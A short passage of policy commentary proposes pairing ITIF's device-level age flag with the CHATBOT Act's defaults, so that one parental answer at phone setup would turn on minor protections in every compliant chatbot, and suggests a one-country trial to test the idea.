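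The idea would be more useful combined with the CHATBOT Act's defaults. ITIF wants the flag to block restricted content, but a chatbot could also use it to switch on its protections for minors. A mother who answered one question when she bought her daughter's phone would then turn on those protections in every chatbot that obeyed the law, including companion apps she had never heard of. Nobody has tested this combination either, but a phone maker could try it in one country and compare how many children received the protections there with how many did elsewhere.
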